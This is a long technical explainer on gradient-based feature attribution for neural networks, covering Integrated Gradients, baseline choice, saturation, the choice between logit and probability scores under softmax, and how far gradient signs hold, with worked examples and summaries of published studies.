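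| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.574 | 0.489 | −0.244 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.711 | 0.411 | −0.206 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.298 | −0.149 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.891 | 0.194 | −0.097 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.937 | 0.118 | −0.059 |

The slope in a averages 0.302 and a travelled a distance of 2, so its contribution is 0.604. The slope in b averages −0.151 over a distance of 1, which gives −0.151. The two add up to 0.453, which matches the rise in probability from 0.500 to 0.953. (With infinitely many points the contribution of a is 0.603.)

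The contributions always sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, a property called completeness. This is because the slopes multiplied by the distances add up, at each point on the line, to the rate at which F changes with α, and adding up that rate over the whole line gives the total change in F.

Gradient times input uses only the slope at the end point and gives 0.181 for a and −0.045 for b. These sum to 0.136, less than a third of the true change, because the slope at p = 0.953 is far below the average slope along the path. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both give a four times the weight of b, with the opposite sign, but their ratios match only because the logit is linear. In the model with the logit 2f(a) − b, gradient times input on the logit gives 0 for a and −1 for b, a total of −1, although the logit rose by 1. Integrated Gradients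 gives −1 for b and 2 for a, because the slope in a is 2 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, which averages 1 over a distance of 2.

The gradient is correct, but Integrated Gradients measures something different. The slope of 0.090 is the sensitivity of the prediction to a at the actual input, while 0.603 is the contribution of a to the rise from the baseline prediction. The slope shows whether nudging a would alter the prediction, but accounting for the prediction requires something like the contribution.

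Sundararajan and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients to a language model that reads a sentence word by word. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave the word "than" a probability of 0.53. Integrated Gradients gave "more" a score of 0.661 and the other words smaller positive and negative scores, for a total of 0.532. The plain gradient gave "more" a score of −0.0009. The output layer cannot explain such a small gradient, because at p = 0.53 the factor p(1 − p) is almost at its maximum of 0.25.

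On images, they blacked out the highest-ranked tenth of the pixels in 150 photographs. The score dropped further when they ranked the pixels by Integrated Gradients than by the plain gradient. They also compared the two methods on 100 photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the object, and Integrated Gradients placed a larger share of the total attribution inside the box in 82 of them. Neither test is conclusive. Blacking out pixels produces images unlike any in the training data, which alone may lower the score, and the box test doesn't allow for the possibility that a network legitimately uses the background.

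### Networks whose workings are known

Testing an attribution method on a trained network is difficult because nobody knows which inputs the network uses. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights by hand in an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. In one task, the network used counts to report whether a string contained certain pairs of letters, such as an *a* with a *b* somewhere after it. Each count increased by tanh(u), where the experimenter sets u. Raising u pushes the tanh further into its flat region without changing the network's answers.

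Hao explained the logit, so no output squashing function was involved. For the string *accb*, a good explanation should highlight the *a* and the *b*. Gradient times input was zero for every letter at u = 8, but Integrated Gradients still gave nonzero values at u = 64.

But the values changed with u. The heat maps for u = 8, 16 and 64 looked different, although the size of the counting step differed by less than 0.001 between these networks. Hao considers this a practical failure of implementation invariance, the principle that two networks computing the same function should receive the same attributions. The heat maps differ partly because the three networks agree on whole letters but not on the fractional letters that Integrated Gradients feeds them along the line from the baseline. When a letter is at 5% of its full value, the counting step is tanh(0.4) = 0.38 for u = 8 and tanh(3.2) =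 0.997 for u = 64.

Another network, which predicted the next closing bracket in a string, was so saturated that every gradient-based method, including Integrated Gradients, gave only zeros. Exact Integrated Gradients attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline, so if the output did change, the sampled points must all have missed the narrow stretch of the path where it changed. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual change reveals this error.

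Hao then deleted letters in order of their attributed importance until none of the target pairs remained in the string. On the counting network, this took 47.5% of the letters on average with Integrated Gradients, close to the best possible 42.7%. It took 65.7% with gradient times input and 97.8% with the plain gradient, slightly more than deleting at random. A second network gave the same answers by stepping through a fixed set of states, but there it took 94.9% with Integrated Gradients, hardly better than chance. Averaging over a path can therefore overcome saturation, but whether it finds the relevant inputs depends on how the network computes its answer, which is usually unknown for a trained network.

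### The choice of baseline

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a contribution. In the worked model, moving the baseline from a = 0, b = 0 to a = 1, b = 2 leaves the baseline probability at 0.5, so the total to explain is still 0.453. The contribution of a is now 0.302. The contribution of b changes from −0.151 to +0.151 because the actual input has a lower b than the new baseline, and lowering b raises the probability.

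Sarpong and Commey list common baselines, including all zeros, the average input, samples from the training data and blurred versions of the image. Zhuo and Ge (2024) say in *IG²* that there is no consensus on which is best. With a black image, the usual default, the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 at every black pixel, so the black fur of a Doberman receives no credit however much the network relies on it. Zhuo and Ge instead construct a baseline for each image by taking an example of another class and altering the original image step by step until the network represents the two similarly. This avoids an arbitrary colour, but the user still has to choose the example.

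### Saturated stretches of the path

A straight path from baseline to input usually also crosses the saturated region, where the output hardly changes. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested whether this part of the path adds as little as one might expect, using 2,500 images and three networks. They split each path where the logit had completed 90% of its rise and computed the contributions of the two parts separately.

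By completeness, the contributions from the second part sum to only 10% of the total change, but their Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) was 2.5 times that of the first part in the Inception-v3 network, and about 1.7 to 1.8 times in the other two. Splitting at 99% gave ratios of 1.6, 1.1 and 0.8. Large positive and negative contributions cancel in the sum but remain in the heat map. A flat curve along the path therefore doesn't imply small gradients. If two inputs change by equal amounts along the path and have slopes of 5 and −5, the output is momentarily constant even though both gradients are large.

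The saturated part also covers more of the path. On average, Inception-v3's prediction had completed 90% of its rise after 28% of the path, so most of the sampled gradients came from the remaining 72%. The heat map for the full path therefore resembled the map from the saturated part (cosine similarity 0.88, where 1 means the same pattern) more than the map from the earlier part (0.63).

The second part also ranked the pixels less well. Blacking out the top-ranked pixels should lower the logit much more than blacking out the bottom-ranked ones. On a measure of this gap, the first part of the path scored 0.28 in Inception-v3, the full path 0.25 and the second part 0.16. The result from the first part also changed least when the researchers added slight noise to the image. They recommend plotting the output along the path before trusting the result, and suggest comparing the result with that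 of a version that stops at the 90% point. Applying the method to the probability weakens the saturated gradients only where the probability approaches 1.

Other researchers have changed the path or the weights. Guided Integrated Gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, and Blur Integrated Gradients follows a sequence of progressively less blurred images. Zhuo and Ge construct their baseline in steps and use those steps as the path. Walker and colleagues keep the straight line but multiply each gradient by the rate at which the logit is changing at that point, so that flat stretches contribute nothing. This method outperformed four earlier ones in their tests on ImageNet.

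Their weighting loses completeness, although they state that the method keeps the axioms of Integrated Gradients under certain conditions. For example, the output of x/2 rises by 0.5 between the baseline 0 and the input 1. The slope and the rate of change along the line are both 0.5, so the weighted integral gives 0.25 instead of 0.5. Changing the path keeps the sum correct but divides it differently between the inputs. The variants can produce cleaner heat maps, but there is still no independent standard for the correct division.

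### What a contribution implies about the next change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that inferring sensitivity from contributions can fail completely. People often make this inference when they take a positive contribution to mean that raising the input would raise the output, or a contribution near zero to mean that the input doesn't matter.

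The paper's main theorem covers methods with two properties. The first is completeness, where the baseline can be a single input or a distribution of inputs. The second is linearity, which requires that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the plain gradient is not complete.

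The theorem covers inferences about how the model behaves when one input moves within a set distance of its present value, such as whether raising the input raises the output on average, or whether the output responds to the input at all. It proves that, for any two such behaviours, no rule that uses only the attributions is guaranteed to tell them apart better than random guessing. The rule's worst-case rates of correct answers under the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which a coin flip achieves.

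The reason is easiest to see with a single input. There, completeness alone fixes the contribution at f(x) − f(x′). Take the input 2 and the baseline 0, and compare three functions that all rise from 0 to 1 between these points:

- 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with slope 0 at x = 2
- x/2, with slope 0.5
- a function that climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then falls to 1, with slope −1

Every complete method gives all three a contribution of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for models with more inputs, adjusting the model further from x can produce any contribution, whatever the model's behaviour near x.

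The theorem rests on two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood, which a black image usually does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain such adjusted functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The inferences are safe for a linear model. The theorem is also compatible with a contribution correctly dividing up the difference from the baseline, and a particular trained network may still behave well. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Their summary is broader than the theorem and different from it, since Integrated Gradients does satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem is about what users can infer from such methods.

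Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient-based test can separate responsive from unresponsive models without error if the change in the input is small enough. They use the same distance for every model in the class, so the result holds only if there is a limit on how sharply the models curve. For example, the function Kt² has slope zero at t = 0 for every K, but with a large enough K it rises steeply within any fixed distance.

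Since the theorem is about the worst case, they also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They changed one input by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether the attributions predicted the model's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient and two related local methods did much better on some of the tabular data. No method clearly beat chance on the image data, so a 10% change was already too large for the gradient to predict the response reliably there. They recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model on changed inputs. This is reliable but can take a lot of compute. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a model responds to a small change in ten inputs.

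### Negative influences near zero

Running the model on changed inputs can also understate negative influences if one measures the result as a probability. A probability of 0.03 can rise by 0.97 but fall by only 0.03, so even a strong negative influence can barely change it.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports an instance of this in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Activation patching replaces an internal component's output with its output on another prompt and measures how the prediction changes. Unlike an input gradient, it measures the effect of a finite change inside the network. The test sentences were like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads (components that move information between words) that make the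 right name less likely.

Zhang and Nanda ran the model on a corrupted prompt, with one name swapped, then restored the original output of one head at a time and recorded the change in the probability of the right name. That probability averaged 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, so no head could have an average effect below −0.03. To count as detected, a harmful head needed an effect below about −0.027, two standard deviations from the mean. One of the two harmful heads scored −0.022 and went undetected. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, the probability started at 0.13 and they detected both heads.

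Zhang and Nanda then replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which lowered the starting probability to 0.0005. Neither harmful head was detectable when they measured probability, but both were when they measured the difference between the logits of the two names. They therefore advise against using probability.

The worked model has the same asymmetry. At a = −1 and b = 1, the logit is −3 and the probability is 0.047. Raising a by 1.5 adds 3 to the logit and 0.453 to the probability. Raising b by 3 subtracts 3 from the logit but only 0.045 from the probability, about a tenth as much. The input gradient doesn't have this asymmetry, because the sigmoid shrinks positive and negative slopes by the same factor. Near a probability of 1, the asymmetry is reversed, and the upper limit hides the effect of inputs that support the prediction.

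## With several classes, does the sign depend on which score is explained?

With more than two classes, the sign depends on whether the logit or the probability is explained. The network computes one logit per class, and raising an input can raise a class's logit while lowering its probability. Molnar's recipe of interpreting the gradient of the class score as a change in probability can therefore give the wrong sign, although it gives the right one under a single sigmoid.

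### From many logits to one probability

The softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … of all the classes into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)

Since all the classes share the denominator, every probability depends on every logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the slopes with the quotient rule:

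∂p_c/∂z_c = p_c(1 − p_c)

∂p_c/∂zₖ = −p_c·pₖ for any other class k

The slope in the class's own logit is the factor familiar from the sigmoid. The slopes in the other logits are negative, because a rival class that gains takes probability away from class c. An input xⱼ usually moves all the logits at once, so the chain rule adds up its effects through each of them, which gives

∂p_c/∂xⱼ = p_c · (∂z_c/∂xⱼ − Σₖ pₖ · ∂zₖ/∂xⱼ)

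The sum is the probability-weighted average of the logit slopes of all classes, including c. The probability of a class therefore rises only if its own logit slope exceeds this average. *ECSEL* (2026), which proposes a classifier built from explicit equations, derives the same condition for proportional changes in a feature.

Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and their logits have slopes 1, 2 and 0 in an input x. The probability-weighted average of the slopes is 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.5.

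| Class | Probability | Logit slope | Logit slope minus average | Probability slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 | +0.5 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.15 |

Class 1 has a logit gradient of +1 and a probability gradient of −0.15. If the logit slopes are constant, raising x by 0.1 raises class 1's logit by 0.1, but its probability falls from 0.300 to 0.285 because class 2's logit rises twice as much.

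The class with the largest logit slope always gains probability, and the class with the smallest always loses it, unless all the slopes are equal. For the classes in between, the sign depends on the current probabilities. If classes 2 and 3 swapped probabilities, the weighted average would be 0.5 and class 1 would have a probability slope of +0.15. A probability gradient can therefore change sign without any logit gradient changing sign, which can't happen with a sigmoid.

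The softmax can also change how inputs rank by slope. Let a second input w have logit slopes of 1, 0 and 0. Both x and w have a slope of 1 on the logit of class 1, but their slopes on its probability are −0.15 and +0.21, respectively. A sigmoid would multiply both slopes by the same factor, so they would stay equal.

With only two classes, the formula reduces to

∂p₁/∂xⱼ = p₁p₂ · (∂z₁/∂xⱼ − ∂z₂/∂xⱼ)

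This is the sigmoid's formula applied to z₁ − z₂, because the softmax of two logits equals σ(z₁ − z₂). The single logit of a yes-or-no classifier corresponds to this difference. The gradient of z₁ alone can have the wrong sign, so it is better to explain a network with two outputs by subtracting one logit from the other before taking the gradient.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The worked model p = σ(2a − b) can be written with two scores, z₁ = 2a − b and z₂ = 0. Adding b − 3a to both gives z₁ = −a and z₂ = b − 3a. Their difference is still 2a − b, so the predictions are the same. But the gradient of z₁ changes from (2, −1) to (−1, 0), which reverses the sign for a and removes the effect of b on z₁.

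The same thing happens with any number of classes and any function g of the inputs. Adding g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by e^(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities and their gradients therefore stay the same, a property called shift invariance, but every logit gradient changes by the gradient of g.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", and point out that much work on explaining neural networks uses them anyway.

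Probability gradients avoid this problem but have a milder one. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a shallow, high-frequency sine wave to the training loss. With a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. So two networks can have very different probability gradients even when their probabilities are nearly identical, though not when they are exactly identical.

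### Why logit gradients look meaningful

Maps of the logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling if training leaves those gradients free to take any form. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by treating a classifier as containing a hidden model of what its inputs look like. They interpret e^(z_c) as proportional to the joint probability density of the input x and class c. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives the softmax, so this interpretation is consistent with the network's predictions.

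Taking logarithms of the softmax splits each logit into two parts:

z_c = ln p_c + ln Σₖ e^(zₖ)

For class 1 in the example, the logit slope of 1 is the sum of a slope of −0.5 in ln p₁ and a slope of 1.5 in the second term, which is the same for all classes. In the density interpretation, the second term measures how common inputs like x are. The gradient of z_c then points toward inputs that are more typical of class c, whether or not moving in that direction helps distinguish c from the other classes. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that logit gradients look meaningful when this hidden density resembles the real distribution of the images.

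They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an 18-layer network. They trained one version with score matching, which brings the slopes of the hidden log density closer to those of the data, and another with a penalty that has the opposite effect. They then generated images by following each network's logit gradients uphill from random inputs, and used a separately trained classifier to identify the class. It correctly classified 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% from the score-matched one and 16% from the one trained with the penalty.

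The quality of the explanations followed the same order. When the researchers replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value, the score-matched network kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary one. Its gradients also identified the pixels unimportant to the ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. This result is easier to explain if logit gradients describe the data than if they mainly describe the network they came from.

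The evidence for the density explanation is incomplete. A fourth network, trained only with a penalty on the size of its gradients, reached 80% in the image-generation test, more than the score-matched network. Smoother gradients could account for some of the improvement. The ordinary network also assigned a higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its hidden model was poor in at least that respect. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce a realistic density. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients, or to use them only on networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty.

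### A planted shift in VGG19

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) used shift invariance to mislead Grad-CAM, a popular method for explaining image classifiers. Grad-CAM starts from the activation maps of a late layer, each of which shows where one learned feature appears in the image. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. These gradients are with respect to internal activations instead of pixels, but the softmax affects them in the same way.

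Lerma and Lucas took VGG19, a standard network trained on ImageNet, and summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer. They multiplied this sum by 10 and added the result to every logit, which left the probabilities unchanged. In their three example photographs, whose targets were a soccer ball, a maze and a dog, Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits moved to the top left corner, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed where they were.

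Further training would not remove the added connection, because the loss doesn't depend on it. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could put such a network in a public repository, where it would be hard to detect. They also think a similar shift could arise unintentionally, but their demonstration doesn't show how often this happens.

GPT-2 has a large offset that nobody added deliberately. Its logit for the target word is typically around −100, according to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026). A constant offset doesn't affect a gradient, but it does affect layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output's value among the inputs. When this method was applied to the raw logit, the value to be divided was large and negative. The credit summed to a negative value in 99.5% of the examples, which inverted the heat maps.

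### Arguments for each score

The main argument for explaining logits is that they avoid saturation at the output. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applies its attribution method for language models to logits because the softmax gradient vanishes when the model gives the next word a probability close to 1. In an image example from Cai's *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), a network identified an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when it used the logit but failed when it used the probability.

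Cai also proves a theorem that makes the argument for probabilities precise. Let E_c be the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class c, before the method discards negative values. The map for the probability of class c is then

p_c · Σₖ pₖ · (E_c − Eₖ)

where the sum runs over the other classes. (Several steps of the printed proof have the difference the wrong way round, but the final formula is correct.) The theorem follows from the softmax gradient, because Grad-CAM combines the gradients linearly. For the three-class example, the same sum gives 0.3 × (0.6 × (1 − 2) + 0.1 × (1 − 0)) = −0.15, as before.

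The subtraction removes regions that support several classes equally. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, while the probability map did not. Parts of a dog could plausibly raise the scores of many animal classes, so the logit map may have been correct about the logit, but it was a misleading explanation of why the network would choose "tiger cat" over "boxer". *Reproducibility review of “Why Not Other Classes”* (2025), a re-examination of an earlier paper on contrastive explanations, likewise finds that starting from the softmax output gives a weighted contrast between classes.

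Lerma and Lucas also argue for using probabilities in general, based on how classifiers are trained. For a correctly classified example, the loss is −ln p_c, so the gradient of p_c alone determines the gradient of the loss, while calculating it from the logits requires the gradients of all the logits. They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits. For Integrated Gradients they recommend probabilities, because with logits the method could give different attributions to two networks that always make the same predictions.

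They also suggest the log probability as an alternative, but in preliminary tests it rarely made a noticeable difference. For plain gradients, this is because the gradient of ln p_c is the gradient of p_c divided by p_c, so the two maps are identical after rescaling. The maps can differ for methods that follow a path, because p_c changes along the way.

Cai proposes explaining the sum z_c + ln p_c, which keeps a strong gradient when the network is confident. This fixes the axolotl example, but the sum still contains a raw logit, so its explanation could still be misleading for the altered VGG19. The sum's gradient can also have the opposite sign to the probability's. For class 1 in the three-class example, the sum's slope is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, although the probability falls.

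### Mixed results in practice

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) compared the two scores on networks where they knew which pixels mattered. They trained each network to assign a chosen class to any image containing a certain trigger pattern, so a good attribution method should rank the trigger's pixels highest. They replaced the top-ranked pixels with the matching pixels from the clean image and checked whether the network still predicted the chosen class. They also measured how much of the trigger the top-ranked pixels covered.

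They tested nine methods on three image datasets. Grad-CAM and a related method tended to neutralise the trigger better with probabilities, while Integrated Gradients and similar methods did better with logits. Lerma and Lucas recommend the opposite for both groups. Results for the plain gradient and closely related methods fluctuated, although these methods located the trigger better with logits.

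The gap between logits and probabilities narrowed on datasets with more classes. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the softmax spreading probability over more classes, but their datasets also differ in image size, which may have contributed.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found the reverse for its own variant of Integrated Gradients. Switching from probabilities to logits lowered the variant's test score in all nine combinations of three datasets and three networks. The paper used a different test, which replaces pixels in ordinary images instead of looking for a planted trigger. Whether probabilities or logits work better thus seems to depend on the method, the data and the test.

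The choice of score matters for language models too. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) used three scores to rank the words and word fragments of a prompt by their importance for predicting the next one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.57 between logit and log probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log probability and probability. The paper explains the differences by the scores' gradients. But the gradient of log probability is the gradient of probability divided by the probability, which is a single positive number, so both gradients put their entries in the same order. Something else must also contribute to the last figure, perhaps a method that combines gradients from several points.

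### A separate sigmoid for each class

In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) describe an extreme case of shift invariance that they call sign collapse. Many image classifiers compute each logit as a weighted sum of feature activations, and a class activation map uses the same weights to show which regions of the image support a class. Subtracting a large constant from every weight lowers all the logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same. But positive weights become negative, and the regions they highlighted disappear from the map.

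To fix this, they add a second output layer with a separate sigmoid for each class. They freeze the rest of the network and train only this new layer to predict, for each class, whether the image belongs to it. The original softmax still selects the class, but the heat map comes from that class's sigmoid. Adding the same function to all the sigmoid logits would change the outputs, so training does constrain each logit on its own. A positive weight then means that a feature raises the score of its class.

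To evaluate the maps, Oh and Noh dimmed the parts of the image that the map did not highlight and measured how far the network's confidence dropped. A smaller drop is better. For Grad-CAM on a VGG-16 network, the average drop fell from 56.1% to 10.0% on photographs of cars but only from 38.9% to 35.7% on photographs of birds. The drop grew in three of the twenty combinations of method, network and dataset, although the paper claims improvement "without exception or trade-offs". For the original class activation map on cars, for example, it rose from 31.5% to 43.6%.

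Results for locating objects in ImageNet photographs were also mixed. With Grad-CAM, the share of images in which the network both named and located the object correctly rose from 37.0% to 44.7% for VGG-16. It fell by slightly less than one percentage point for each of two other networks.

The new layer's sigmoid for "tiger cat" responds to evidence that a tiger cat is present, while the softmax compares that class with all the others. A feature shared by cats and dogs could have a positive weight in the sigmoid without changing the softmax's relative probabilities for cats and dogs. The sign is well defined, but it describes the added classifier rather than the one that made the prediction.

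### Comparing two named classes

A third choice is to explain the difference between two logits, z_c − zₖ. Any function added to both cancels, so the difference is unaffected by the shifts that make single logits unreliable. It also equals ln(p_c/pₖ), the log-odds of one class against the other, and it doesn't flatten just because p_c is close to 1. Zhang and Nanda used such a difference to detect harmful attention heads that couldn't be seen using the probability.

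*Finer-CAM* (2025) applies this idea to classes that look alike. Blue grosbeaks and grandalas are blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Grad-CAM on the logit for "blue grosbeak" mostly highlighted the body, which looks similar in both species. Explaining the difference between their logits is meant to highlight the features that distinguish them. Users can also adjust the strength of the comparison, but at settings between the single logit and the full difference, a function added to both logits cancels only in part.

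The sign of a logit difference's slope depends on the class chosen for comparison. In the three-class example, the slope for class 1 is 1 − 2 = −1 against class 2 and 1 − 0 = +1 against class 3. Raising x therefore makes class 1 less likely relative to class 2 but more likely relative to class 3. Neither comparison alone shows whether the probability of class 1 rises or falls.

The log-odds ln(p_c/(1 − p_c)) compare the class with all the others together, which is useful when no particular rival is of interest. Their gradient is the probability gradient divided by p_c(1 − p_c), which is positive, so the signs always match. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses the negative of this score to trace a language model's predictions to its training documents. It shows that as p_c approaches 1, the gradient of the log probability with respect to the logits vanishes, but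 the gradient of the log-odds does not.

The scores give the following slopes for class 1 in the example.

| Score explained | Slope in x | Affected by shifting all logits? | Must vanish as p₁ nears 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | +1 | Yes | No |
| Probability | −0.15 | No | Yes |
| Log probability | −0.50 | No | Yes |
| Logit difference from class 2 | −1 | No | No |
| Logit difference from class 3 | +1 | No | No |
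| Log-odds against all other classes | −0.71 | No | No |

For a single prediction, the plain gradients of the probability, the log probability and the log-odds against all other classes differ only by positive factors, so they give the same signs, the same ranking of inputs and, after rescaling, the same heat map. The advantage of the log-odds is numerical. At the axolotl's level of confidence, single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability to 1, but software can calculate the log-odds accurately as z_c − ln Σ e^(zₖ), summing over the other classes. Using the log-odds prevents saturation at the output, but saturation can still occur inside the network.

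## How far from the input does the sign of a gradient hold?

The sign of a gradient entry is guaranteed to give the direction of the prediction's change only for very small changes to the input. Depending on the shape of the model's function, it can hold for changes of any size or for almost none beyond that. With a single sigmoid at the output, checking the logit is enough, because a sigmoid never reverses the direction of an effect, although it can make equal steps up and down have unequal effects.

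### Signs that hold everywhere

An input has a global sign if the logit's derivative in that input never changes sign, at any values of the inputs. In a linear model the derivative is a constant coefficient, so its sign is global. The coefficient on study time h in the exam model is 1.5, so more study raises the predicted chance of passing for every student. Curved models can have global signs too. If 4·ln(1 + h) replaced the term 1.5h, the slope in study time would be 4/(1 + h), which shrinks as h grows but stays positive, so the model would still be monotone in h.

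A product of two inputs in the logit usually removes the guarantee that the gradient keeps the same sign everywhere, even if the logit is linear in each input separately. The small grid program described earlier had the slope 1 − x₂ in its centre cell, which turns negative once x₂ passes 1. With a softmax over three or more classes, even linear logits don't guarantee that the gradient of a class probability keeps the same sign everywhere.

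A neural network can be designed to be monotone in an input, so that raising the input never lowers the logit. Each path from the input to the output adds a product of weights and local slopes to the derivative, and ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never slope downward. If no weight on these paths is negative, every term in the sum is zero or positive. The network then cannot represent an effect that reverses, so the design suits inputs for which a reversal would make no sense. Ordinary training produces weights of both signs, so it does not guarantee monotonicity.

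### A sign that reverses

A logit with a single peak is enough to make the sign fail:

z = 1 − (x − 2)²

At x = 1.5, the logit has a slope of 1 and the probability has a slope of 0.22, so a small increase in x raises the prediction. A larger increase takes x past the peak at 2, where the prediction starts to fall.

| Increase in x | New x | Logit slope there | p | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
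| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.679 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.719 | +0.039 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.731 | +0.052 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | −0.5 | 0.719 | +0.039 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.679 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | −3 | 0.223 | −0.456 |

The slope stays positive for increases of up to 0.5, but the predicted probability stays above its starting value of 0.68 for increases of up to 1. After an increase of 2, it has dropped to 0.22.

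Both distances can be bounded using the slope and the curvature. Suppose the slope of the logit at the starting point is g, and its second derivative in x is at most K in absolute value. The slope can change by at most K per unit of x, so it keeps its sign for a distance of at least |g|/K. After a step h in the direction that raises the logit, the logit has risen by at least |g|h − Kh²/2, which is positive until h reaches 2|g|/K. In the example, g = 1 and K = 2, so these bounds are 0.5 and 1.

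The sign of a small logit slope may therefore hold only for a short distance. A small probability slope is less informative, since it may be small only because the prediction is confident. The bound is seldom usable for neural networks, because K is rarely known for a trained network, and no finite K exists for a ReLU network, whose slope jumps at kinks.

Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten twos from eights in images of 16 by 16 pixels. They then followed the gradient a long way from each image, taking several equal steps in the direction that made its class less likely, without recomputing the gradient. Some twos turned into eights, but some eights never turned into twos, probably because they lay deep among the other eights. For eights outside the training set, the steps erased most of the digit and added a little at the bottom.

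### Peaks and empty regions

At a peak the gradient is zero, so it has no sign. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with three clusters of points side by side in a plane. The middle cluster belongs to one class and the two outer clusters belong to the other, so only the horizontal position matters. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at its maximum and both gradient entries are zero, so the gradient there can't be used to tell which position matters.

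The second derivatives distinguish the two. Baehrens and colleagues compute the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, and take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This is the direction in which the probability of leaving the class curves upward most sharply. In their example it is horizontal, so the Hessian shows that horizontal position matters, but not which way to move, since both ways lead to the other class. In the single-peak example, the probability at x = 2 has a slope of 0 and a second derivative of −0.39. The estimated drop in probability for a step of 0.5 in either direction is therefore 0.049, and the true drop is 0.052. Where the probability is completely flat, the second derivatives are also zero, so this remedy fails.

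Signs can also mislead far from the training data. In the same paper, Baehrens and colleagues use a Gaussian process classifier, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples and returns to a probability of 0.5 when no examples are nearby. If the classifier predicts the negative class near the edge of the data, moving away from the data raises the probability of the positive class toward 0.5. Some of their gradient arrows therefore pointed away from the positive examples. These gradients were tiny, so they hardly affect a ranking of features by size, but a plot that draws all arrows at the same length hides how small they are. The sign is correct for the model, but it comes from the model's default prediction rather than a pattern in the data.

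### The mutagenicity experiment

The best evidence that local signs can be informative comes from a larger experiment by Baehrens and colleagues on mutagens, substances that cause DNA mutations and that drug developers try to avoid. The experiment used 6,512 compounds with results from the Ames test, the standard laboratory test for mutagenicity. Each compound was described by how often each of 142 molecular substructures occurs in it. Baehrens and colleagues trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and computed the probability gradient for each of the other 4,512. The classifier ranked a random mutagen above a random non-mutagen about 84% of the time.

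Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures tend to make a molecule mutagenic and that five others counteract this. For each of the fifteen, the researchers plotted the gradient entries of all the test compounds. Nine of the ten toxic substructures had mostly positive entries, and all five detoxifying ones had mostly negative entries. The exception was aromatic nitrosamine, which seemed irrelevant to the classifier. Very few compounds contained it, and too few of those were in the training set. The overall result held in ten further random splits of the data.

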